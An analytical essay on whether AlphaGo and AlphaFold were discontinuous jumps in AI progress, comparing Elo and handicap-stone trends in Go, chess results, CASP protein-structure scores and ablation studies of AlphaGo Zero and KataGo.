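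The lower ratings agree well with other evidence. DeepMind tied the scale to Fan Hui's existing rating of 2,908 and included all ten games he played against AlphaGo, five formal and five informal. AlphaGo won eight, and an 80 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. That puts AlphaGo at about 3,150, very close to the published figure. Handicap games also support the ratings. The single-machine version of AlphaGo, rated 2,890, gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77 percent of the games. Under DeepMind's rules, that handicap was worth three free moves. A 77 percent score adds about 0.9 of a stone, so the lead was about 3.9 stones. At 230 points per stone, the rating gap of 961 points implies a similar lead of 4.2 stones.

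The two highest ratings, those of Master and AlphaGo Zero, are less secure because they depend on games among DeepMind's own programs. A program that has learned mainly from playing itself may be especially good at beating similar programs, so a small improvement can produce a lopsided score that it would not achieve against other opponents. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that without human games, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". To limit this bias, DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but it used no comparable human results to rate Master and AlphaGo Zero.

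Master won 60 online games in a row. A player who wins 95 percent of games has less than a 5 percent chance of doing that, so Master was probably at least that dominant, which means a lead of at least 500 Elo points over those opponents. The published ratings imply a much bigger lead. According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above that of the best human players, which puts those players a little below 3,700 and more than 1,100 points behind Master. The online games had short time limits, which may have favoured the program. They show that Master was far stronger than any person, but they can't confirm more than about half of the lead that the ratings imply.

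### Christiano's estimate

Christiano worked out his estimate in a written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, during which it roughly doubled. He first measured progress in stones, counting a gain of 4 or 5 over about four years, from the best programs of 2012 to the version that beat Fan Hui. One of those stones came from using more computing power during play. The resulting rate of one stone a year was close to the existing trend. He thought this version was within one or two stones of the best humans, so overtaking them was "really just not a big discontinuity".

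Christiano read the 2017 ratings as showing that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) had gained about another 8 stones. That put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, with about 3 of those due to computing power. He suggested that it was six years ahead of schedule, then lowered this to five to allow for inflated ratings.

Later in the same exchange, he redid the calculation in Elo:

1. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 system.
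2. Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year.
3. The gain therefore equalled 3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress.
4. Five years had passed since 2012, so AlphaGo Zero was 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead.
5. Hardware used during play explained at least two of those years, and self-play had inflated the ratings at the top.

Christiano first said this sounded like seven to nine years. He then said his overall best guess was probably ten, and conceded that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also said he had understated how much of the gap lay between the older programs and Lee Sedol's level.

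The baseline in the first step is questionable. The gap of 3,200 points is close to the 3,256 points between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, but DeepMind's tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, not a program from 2012. Christiano's five years are right if programs had already reached that level in 2012, as the handicap matches suggest. If the level was new in 2015, only two years had passed and AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead. Which estimate is right depends on whether the slow years before AlphaGo count as time in which the old trend should have continued.

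The rate is uncertain too. A full stone a year would be 230 Elo points, which would shorten the 11 years to about nine. Progress may also have sped up after 2006, when programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that in 2008 the program MoGo needed nine stones to beat an 8-dan professional. By 2012, Zen needed four against a 9-dan. On Wedd's conversion, that is a gain of about five stones in four years, or roughly 300 Elo points a year. But two wins are weak evidence, and MoGo's opponent thought the program was already 2 or 3 dan, which would imply slower progress.

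The table below repeats Christiano's division and subtraction for each version, always using Crazy Stone's rating as the baseline. It makes no deduction for hardware or inflated ratings.

| Version | Points above baseline | Years ahead: 200 a year, baseline 2012 | Years ahead: 200 a year, baseline 2015 | Years ahead: 300 a year, baseline 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,215 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
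| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2,929 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 11 | 14 | 6 |

How far ahead of trend AlphaGo was depends on the version as well as the trend chosen. The version that beat Lee Sedol was between two and eight years ahead, and AlphaGo Zero was between six and 14. People who disagree about whether AlphaGo was slightly early or more than a decade early may be talking about different programs.

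Christiano's two deductions are harder to put numbers on. His two-year deduction for hardware equals 400 points at 200 points a year, about what four doublings of computing power would have added to an older program. However, the old trend already included ordinary improvements in hardware, so only the hardware beyond that should count against AlphaGo Zero. Hardware used during play also can't explain the whole gap. When DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero's network choose moves without search, a method that needs very little computing, it still rated 3,055, over 1,100 points above Crazy Stone. Every 500 points of inflation in AlphaGo Zero's rating would take two and a half years off the estimate at Christiano's rate. Estimates of seven and ten years are both defensible.

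AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it. At the old rate of 200 points a year, AlphaGo Fan was three to six years ahead. AlphaGo Lee added about two and a half years, Master nearly five, and AlphaGo Zero about one. None of these steps reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Under its convention that two surprising results in a row establish a new trend, Master would hardly count as a jump, because AlphaGo was by then improving at well over 1,000 points a year. Christiano's figure combines two years of work at DeepMind into a single jump. That is fair for measuring how far one laboratory got ahead of the old trend, but it doesn't mean that a decade of progress happened all at once.

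Being ahead of the trend is also different from being ahead of competitors. Other programs improved quickly after DeepMind published its methods in January 2016. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap that March and another with a two-stone handicap in July. In July 2017, Zen and the Taiwanese program CGI each won two games without a handicap against Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan professional. Rivals therefore reached top professional level less than a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although DeepMind's best programs were much stronger by then.

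### The dispute over stones

Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's use of handicap stones to measure Go strength. He asked what the chess graph would look like if people measured strength in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks were compressed in Elo or only in stones. Elo seemed to him the obvious measure, and he worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a scale on which AlphaGo seemed predictable. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap.

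Christiano answered that each of his stones already stood for a fixed Elo gap, the one DeepMind's 2016 paper gives for one amateur dan grade. He also pointed out that the graph dated from 2014, so it wasn't drawn with hindsight. Grace's report actually dates from December 2013, almost two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

That answers the charge that someone invented the trend afterwards. But Yudkowsky had a point about compression, and the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. On Wedd's scale, Zen was about 5.5 dan in March 2012. Adding one stone a year gives 9.5 dan in March 2016, and Lee Sedol counts as 9 dan, so AlphaGo beat him almost exactly on schedule when measured in handicap stones. In Elo, the best humans were about 1,750 points above Crazy Stone, more than seven of Christiano's 230-point stones. At his rate of 200 points a year, a program starting at Crazy Stone's level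 in 2012 would not have caught up until about 2020.

The two scales diverge because strong players make fewer mistakes. A one-stone handicap is more likely to decide a game between professionals than between amateurs, so each stone corresponds to more Elo points among stronger players. This probably explains much of the difference between Christiano's first estimate and his last. He first treated the gap between good amateur programs and Lee Sedol as a few stones, and it became much wider when he switched to Elo.

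Computer scientist Ed Felten describes a related problem in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Anyone can turn steady growth in Elo ratings into exponential growth by exponentiating the ratings, and the new numbers predict exactly the same results. Felten argues for plain Elo because chess officials chose it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly at 200 points. Exponentiating the ratings would not affect a discontinuity measured in years, provided the researcher fits the matching kind of curve. Replacing Elo with handicap stones is different because it shrinks the top of the scale more than the bottom.

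Before 2015, every Go program played at amateur level, where one handicap stone is worth about 230 Elo points. The data from that period therefore don't show whether programs at professional level would have kept gaining one stone a year or a constant number of Elo points a year. Chess programs kept gaining Elo at a steady rate as they approached and passed the best humans, which favours using Elo to extend the Go trend, and so favours Christiano's larger estimate over his smaller one.

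Yudkowsky also suspected that the claims of 5-dan play in 2012 depended on unusually favourable conditions, such as fast games. His suspicion has some support, because Zen reached 6 dan on KGS with only 15 seconds per move. The British Go Association also notes that it is unclear how seriously professionals took the exhibition matches. But the games against Takemiya had much longer time limits, and Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, lost a game in each of his matches even with an hour per side. A starting level of about 5 dan therefore looks roughly right. If it were a stone too high, AlphaGo's jump would be about a year bigger.

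### The chess record

Chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, according to Grace, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress on the Swedish list. Yudkowsky had guessed, though not with much confidence, that the chess graph would rise somewhat faster around Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs. The Swedish list only partly tests this guess because it covers programs that run on standard computers, which leaves out Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Christiano thought the last entry on the list probably used an early form of neural-network evaluation, and he wanted at least one later data point before judging the effect.

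AlphaZero's chess result allows a more direct comparison. In 2017 DeepMind matched it against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Truth from Zero* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. The match may overstate AlphaZero's lead because, according to commenters on Felten's post, Stockfish had to play without its library of openings and could not save time for difficult moves.

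A general version of the method that put AlphaGo Zero roughly ten years ahead in Go gained about two years in chess. One likely reason is that chess programs were already very strong, after decades of work by many more people than had worked on Go. Another is that there was little room left to improve. Felten cites research that puts perfect chess at a rating of about 3,600, compared with 3,400 for Stockfish and perhaps 3,500 for AlphaZero, so no program could have gained ten years' worth of Elo, 500 points, over Stockfish. The size of a jump therefore depends heavily on the state of the field beforehand, and the small jump in chess doesn't show that the method was weak.

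### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts also found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The start date comes from the rough estimates behind the trend in the 2013 report, which suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level much earlier, since the British Go Association says the first known program, from 1968, could just beat a beginner.

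Grace uses 2017 as the end date, although AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie that May didn't prove that it was better than him overall. AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against a version of Master. Grace reasons that if the May program would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would probably have won more than half. If the match against Lee Sedol is considered enough, the end date is 2016, which barely changes the total.

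Go programs took 30 years to cross the human range, but that total gives only their average speed, so it is compatible with a big jump at the end. The range from 30 kyu to the best professional covers nearly 40 stones on Wedd's scale, and by 2012 programs had gained all but the last three or four. If they had gained those in a single afternoon that year, the crossing would still have taken at least 25 years. Nearly half of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the older program Crazy Stone, about 1,500 of 3,256 Elo points, was also above the level of the best human players.

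Go programs' slow passage through the human range counts against Yudkowsky's 2016 claim that AI programs pass through it quickly. Chess took about as long. Programs entered the human range by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. Yudkowsky's claim fits better within the narrow band of professional strength in Go, where AlphaGo took only five months to go from beating Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, to beating Lee Sedol.

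## Protein-structure accuracy at CASP

Progress in protein-structure prediction is much better documented than progress in computer Go, because CASP measures it with regular blind tests, while the Go trend has to be pieced together from amateur ranks and exhibition matches. But the choice of baseline matters even more than it did for Go. Researchers made almost no progress on the hardest proteins for about ten years, then improved quickly for several years. AlphaFold 2 looks decades early compared with the trend over the whole period, but only a few years early compared with the recent trend.

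### The record up to 2016

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods worked poorly in practice, and some had apparently "predicted" structures they already knew. CASP's founders wanted a test that ruled this out. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first round, predictions for proteins without a usable template were essentially random. The second round went slightly better, but the *New York Times* headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

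Up to CASP5 in 2002, entrants improved mainly on targets of intermediate difficulty. Better search tools helped them find more distantly related proteins whose known structures could serve as templates. After that, overall progress largely stopped until CASP12 in 2016.

AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, puts the end of the standstill a little earlier. AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed that year, plotted the leading groups' average scores on free-modelling targets, the hardest class. The curve was roughly flat for ten years before CASP10 in 2012, then rose slightly at CASP11 and clearly at CASP12.

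The gains came from the old idea that two amino acids in contact in the folded protein tend to mutate together, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. A multiple sequence alignment, a table of related protein sequences, therefore contains hints about which parts of the chain are close to each other. Researchers had tried to use these hints since the first CASP rounds, but they couldn't tell direct contacts from indirect correlations until about 2010, when new statistical methods made this possible by analysing all the pairs at once. These methods needed many related sequences, which most of the hard targets at CASP11 lacked, so they made little difference until CASP12.

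CASP scores thus barely moved for several years while researchers developed the methods that would later raise them. The gains of 2016 would have seemed more sudden to someone who followed only the scores than to someone who also read the research.

### AlphaFold in 2018

At CASP13, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. Several leading groups had started using neural networks to estimate the distances between amino acids, and DeepMind's AlphaFold did this best.

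AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's gain with the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12. By that standard, AlphaFold made about 1.8 rounds of progress in a single round, while the runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, made almost exactly one. So the rest of the field was on trend, and AlphaFold was a little under two years ahead of the field. AlQuraishi told readers to take these figures with "a mountainful of salt" because the baseline covered so few rounds.

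AlQuraishi's account of the methods leads to a similar estimate. Jinbo Xu's group had published a method for predicting distances only weeks before the results, but used a fairly simple procedure to turn those distances into a structure. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding procedure but still used cruder predictions of which amino acids touch. AlphaFold gained as much as both improvements together. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind the field might have combined them by CASP14, though he called this highly speculative.

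He also pointed out that the advance from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large in absolute terms but had received little press coverage. AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

AlQuraishi expected academic groups to improve quickly, because he attributed about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas that DeepMind explained at the conference. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that by CASP14 other groups had overtaken the 2018 version of AlphaFold. Even the automatic servers, which work without human help, did about as well as the best entrants of 2018.

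### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead. To compare rounds, CASP's organisers plot the best score for each target against the target's difficulty and fit a line. In 2018 the line fell to a little above 60 for the hardest targets. In 2020 it started at about 95 for the easiest targets and fell only to about 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90, the level the organisers consider competitive with experiment. Among free-modelling targets, about 30 percent scored above 90 and three quarters scored at least 80.

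On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 and the next-best groups below 60. Those groups' predictions had roughly the right overall shape, but AlphaFold 2's also had most of the details right. In one case that AlQuraishi describes, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next-best prediction scored about 20, which is no better than chance.

Sources differ on how often AlphaFold 2 came first. Shortly after the conference, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gave it 88 wins on 97 targets, which implies nine losses. Kryshtafovych and colleagues later wrote that another group had scored higher on only four of the final 96 targets. Most of the difference probably comes from targets that DeepMind skipped. It submitted 93 predictions, so four of the nine losses would be targets without an entry. That leaves five defeats, one more than Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported, and the change in the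 target list could account for the extra one.

Some of AlphaFold 2's low scores were not clear failures either. Only five of its predictions scored below 70. Three of these were for proteins in larger complexes, where neighbouring chains can change a protein's shape, but DeepMind had to predict each chain on its own. Experimenters had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is often used for flexible proteins with no single fixed shape. For one of these two, the best predictions fitted the laboratory measurements better than the experimenters' structure did.

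Unusually easy targets can't explain the result. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the conference, reports that the assessors judged the free-modelling targets the hardest so far, because they resembled known structures even less than the targets in earlier rounds did. Easy targets would also have helped the other groups.

### AlQuraishi's forecast

After CASP14, people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as evidence that he had predicted AlphaFold 2. He wrote in the post that if the trend continued at the faster pace AlphaFold had set, then perhaps in two more rounds, by 2022, researchers could call the problem solved "in terms of gross topology", with a mean GDT_TS of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also suspected that people had left CASP13 too optimistic, since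 DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

AlQuraishi firmly denied having predicted AlphaFold 2. He had expected the overall shapes to be right by 2022, with a median score between 70 and 90, but didn't expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had reached a median of around 80, which would have meant doing in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4.

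He gives the same comparison in ångströms. In 2018 he expected the typical error in backbone atom positions to be about 4 Å by 2022, and he thought the second-best group of 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.6 Å. He had not expected that accuracy before the end of the decade, and might have said it was impossible without physically simulating the atoms. CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough models in 2008, partly on a similar assumption that methods based on data alone would never reach atomic accuracy.

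So there are two ways to count how early AlphaFold 2 was:

- **Against the published forecast,** a mean of about 85 by 2022, AlphaFold 2 was two years early. It also exceeded the target, since the best predictions at CASP14 averaged only slightly below 90.
- **Against the expectation of fine detail in the late 2020s,** it was seven to nine years early.

The second figure better captures what surprised AlQuraishi, but it depends on his memory because he didn't state that expectation in the 2018 post. Both figures describe one expert's expectations rather than the record of past scores.

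### Years of progress in the scores

The published figures for the hardest targets allow a rough version of AI Impacts' calculation. The best scores were about 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 85 in 2020. The baseline could be any of three trends:

1. **The whole record to 2016.** Predictions for these targets were essentially random in 1994, and random models score about 20. Going from 20 to 40 in 22 years is 0.9 points a year.
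2. **The recent record to 2016.** If the 20 points gained in 2018 were worth 1.8 ordinary rounds, as AlQuraishi's estimate suggests, an ordinary round brought about 11 points, or 5.6 a year.
3. **The latest round only.** From 2016 to 2018, the best scores rose by 10 points a year.

| Baseline | Points a year | Years ahead in 2018 | Years ahead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2016 | 0.9 | 20 | 26 |
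| 2012 to 2016 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 | – | 0.5 |

Both DeepMind entries easily pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the long baseline, but neither passes it on either of the shorter baselines, where AlphaFold 2 is almost exactly on the trend that the first AlphaFold had set.

The middle baseline seems the most reasonable. By 2018 researchers knew why scores had started to rise, and they had no reason to expect them to stagnate again. AI Impacts' rule about two surprising results in a row also supports this baseline, although the gain in 2014 was barely large enough to be surprising. The third baseline depends on a single interval, and much of the gain in that interval came from DeepMind's own first entry. The middle figure is still rough, because it applies AlQuraishi's ratio, which he calculated from the top groups' average scores, to the best scores by anyone on the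 hardest targets.

The scale also limits how large the jump could be. At 5.6 points a year, an entrant in 2020 would have needed 12 years' worth of progress, or 67 points, to be ten years ahead of trend. Starting from 60, that would have required a score of 127 on a scale that ends at 100, so no method could have achieved a ten-year discontinuity on this baseline. Chess also had too little room left for improvement when AlphaZero arrived.

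Because GDT_TS has a practical limit of 90 to 95, it also compresses differences between very good models. A stricter version, GDT_HA ("high accuracy"), halves the distance cutoffs and averages the percentages of atoms within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. A model with 25 percent of its atoms within 0.5 ångströms, 50 percent within 1, 70 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 77.5 on GDT_TS but about 59 on GDT_HA. In 2018 AlQuraishi plotted the same rounds on both scales. GDT_HA also showed a good upward trend, but by that measure the field was much further from a solution. A method whose main advantage is accurate detail can therefore lead by more points on GDT_HA. Whether that lead would also represent more years of progress depends on how fast GDT_HA scores had been rising before.

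Any trend in CASP scores rests on very few measurements. Our World in Data's (2022) series of the best accuracy at each CASP covers only eight rounds, from 2006 to 2020, and AlQuraishi's baseline uses three. The proteins change each round, so a difference of a few points may be due more to the proteins than to the methods. For the hardest class, the experimental structures also tend to be less precise, which lowers the score of even a perfect prediction. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop from 95 to 85 was due to this imprecision.

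CASP is held every two years, so its results also can't show how suddenly a lab made its progress. DeepMind might have gained its 25 points in one step or through dozens of small improvements, and the results would look the same.

### Whether AlphaFold 2 solved the problem

John Moult, who chairs CASP, said at the end of the 2020 conference that researchers had solved structure prediction for single protein chains. Most people there seem to have agreed, but the word "solved" caused a long argument.

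Part of the disagreement was over how accurate predictions had to be for the problem to count as solved. The older definition required only the correct fold, which corresponds to a score above about 50. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that by this definition the 2018 methods had already solved the problem for most targets, though AlQuraishi said at the time that it was neither solved nor nearly solved. The breakthrough came in 2018 and involved several groups if the standard is the correct fold, but if the standard is experimental accuracy, only DeepMind achieved it, in 2020.

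People also disagreed about which problem AlphaFold 2 had solved. AlQuraishi thought that it could reliably predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms, given a list of related sequences. It did not predict how several chains fit together, which shapes a flexible protein switches between, or the process by which a chain folds. Lupas and colleagues consider the basic problem solved for most proteins, but not the broader problem of how a protein's sequence determines the way it folds, moves and recognises its partners. According to the Oxford account, AlphaFold 2 could likewise predict structures but not explain folding.

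AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, competent experts know which pieces they need, even if the work is long and expensive. In a scientific problem, they don't know how to reach a solution, so they can't say whether it will take a year or a century. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining tasks, including predicting complexes, into engineering. He still considered the folding process a scientific problem, and thought the shapes of flexible proteins might be one too.

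Practical use matters more to the takeoff debate than the label, and CASP14 directly tested Yudkowsky's premise about thresholds. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost ten years to work out the structure of a protein from a microbe's membrane. They had X-ray measurements but needed a good approximate model to interpret them. One of the CASP14 assessors remarked that the anonymous group 427 had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. Lupas's group offered its protein as a test because nobody knew its structure. Group 427 was AlphaFold 2, and its model quickly led Lupas's group to the structure. The next-best models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use.

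In a similar case from the Oxford account, another laboratory worked on a membrane protein for about two years, then used AlphaFold 2's models to solve its structure within hours.

These cases support the idea of a threshold. For the first protein, a model that scored about 55 was of little use to the experimenters, while one that scored about 80 solved their problem. But 25 points is a large difference on this scale, more than the field gained on hard targets between 1994 and 2016. The example shows usefulness rising suddenly after a big improvement in accuracy, but Yudkowsky's argument also needs cases where a small improvement is enough.

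### CASP since 2020

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022. It had released AlphaFold 2's code the year before, and the most successful entrants built on it. The Decoder's *CASP15* reports moderate gains on single proteins and quotes Moult as saying accuracy was already so high that it was hard to improve. No single group stood out. As in Go, rivals caught up after DeepMind published its methods, and this time they could also use its code.

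CASP15's big advance was in complexes, where two or more chains fit together. Entrants had made only small gains on complexes in 2020. Assessors check which amino acids touch across the boundary between chains, and combine the share of real contacts that a model predicts with the share of its predicted contacts that are real. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a "huge increase" on this measure between 2020 and 2022 and attributes it directly to AlphaFold methods. In 2021 the CASP organisers had called complexes the next barrier likely to fall, partly because researchers had only begun to apply the new methods to them. This supports AlQuraishi's view that complexes had become an engineering problem.

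Scores for single proteins hardly changed at CASP16 in 2024, although by then DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which also handles molecules other than proteins. The 2025 overview attributes this mainly to the limits of the experimental data, because most predictions already agree with experiment about as well as they can. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* adds that for every target at least one entrant found the right fold. The remaining difficulties mostly involve large proteins. Of the 21 targets with a best score below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

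The experimental limit can't explain the slowdown on complexes. The contact score averaged about 0.8 out of 1, and the organisers think experimental accuracy would allow a higher score. Some of the small gain since 2022 may be due to easier targets. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* also found that AlphaFold 3 was only slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2.

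The structures of antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict. An antibody and its target don't share a long evolutionary history, so their sequences lack the correlated mutations that help with other complexes. One group did well on several of these structures by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but scores were still poor for three of the eight complexes.

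The methods have transferred badly to RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. At CASP15 and CASP16, neural networks were no better than older approaches, and both did very poorly without a related structure to copy. The organisers think the main reason is that researchers have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Results were also generally poor for molecules that switch between several shapes, although CASP has tested only a few. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins went better. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every entrant, but many predictions still fell short of experimental accuracy.

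CASP (2026), the organisers' description of the seventeenth round, refers to "enormous jumps" in 2020 and 2022 and signs of a "performance plateau" in 2024. The organisers focused CASP17 on tasks that were still difficult, including antibodies, RNA, flexible molecules and very large proteins.

The organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures. Rankings only compare entrants with one another, so these first places don't show whether accuracy on complexes has started to rise quickly again.

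## What experiments on the two systems show

Elo ratings and CASP scores measure how much a system improved, but not what caused the improvement. A large gain might come from one new idea, dozens of small improvements published together, or more computing power. Researchers can partly distinguish these causes by ablation, which means removing or swapping one component of a system to measure what it contributes. DeepMind ran ablations on both systems, and outsiders who rebuilt them have run more. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from a few design choices, while AlphaFold 2 combines many more ideas, some of which can substitute for one another.

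### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind first trained the move-proposing network to predict the moves of human experts. The program also judged positions by playing fast simulated games from them to the end. AlphaGo Zero has a single network and does not use these fast simulated games. The network takes the board position and its recent history, and outputs a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move.

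The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats five steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
2. **Play.** For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it. After that it plays the move the search tried most often.
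3. **Record.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position together with the search's proportions, π, and the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. **Learn.** The training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. **Compare.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

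During the search, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and k is a constant. The second part is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice depends increasingly on Q(a). The search therefore stops favoring a move that the network rated highly if it leads to bad positions.

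The loop depends on this correction. Silver and colleagues explain that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by imitating it. The next search then starts from better probabilities and finds better moves again. The network also learns to evaluate positions from the result of each game, which the rules of Go determine.

Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which for each position is

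l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of one half each, while the search tries the first three times as often as the second. The term is then about 0.69, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave the first move three quarters and the second one quarter. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a small constant. This term discourages very large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games.

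Most of these ingredients were old. Self-play had already produced strong backgammon and checkers programs, although these relied on hand-designed features. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Another group had trained a network to imitate tree search in Atari games but never used the trained network in the search. DeepMind had also retrained one of AlphaGo Lee's networks on the program's own games over several rounds. AlphaGo Zero's central new idea is arguably the closed loop in which search improves the network and the network improves the search. DeepMind's researchers designed the learning method, and the loop never changes it.

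### What made AlphaGo Zero strong

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had suggested might occur. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of influence and territory. It passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, halfway through its three-day run, although DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee for several months. This progress looks abrupt on a scale of years, even though it was gradual from hour to hour. Go programs had taken over 30 years to get from the level of human beginners to that of the best players, but AlphaGo Zero's three days don't include the time DeepMind spent inventing the method.

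DeepMind tested the value of human games by training a second network of the same design to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The experiment shows that self-play produced a stronger player than imitation did, but it doesn't show whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play.

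A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to answering this. Master used the same type of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. Its rating was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, and AlphaGo Zero's was another 327 points higher. About three quarters of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee was therefore achieved with human knowledge still in the system. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from a 40-day run with a larger network, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Removing human games evidently did no harm, but it was not the main source of the jump.

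The network's design mattered more. DeepMind compared four designs, all trained on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Each used either separate networks for predicting moves and winners or one merged network, and either the older type of layer or residual layers. A residual layer, an idea from image recognition, adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about another 600. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. It also saved computing time, although Silver and colleagues think the main benefit was that a network with two tasks has to learn features useful for both.

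At the old trend of 200 points a year, each change equalled about three years of progress. Together they add up to nearly all of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. But the comparison makes the older design look better than it should, because all four networks learned from games played by the finished AlphaGo Zero. The experiment didn't test how far the older networks would have got by learning from games they generated themselves.

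Removing search had a much larger effect. It lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points, leaving it roughly as strong as the full version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Tree search thus had the largest effect of any component, though it had been standard in Go programs for about a decade. It had become so valuable because the new network guided it well.

### The same result for a fiftieth of the cost

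The large amount of hardware that AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero used to generate their training games was probably not essential. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that uses the same kind of loop and also starts from random play. After training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years and ELF about 74, roughly 50 times as much.

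Wu measured where the savings came from by removing one technique at a time in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how many times as long each weakened version took to reach the full version's strength.

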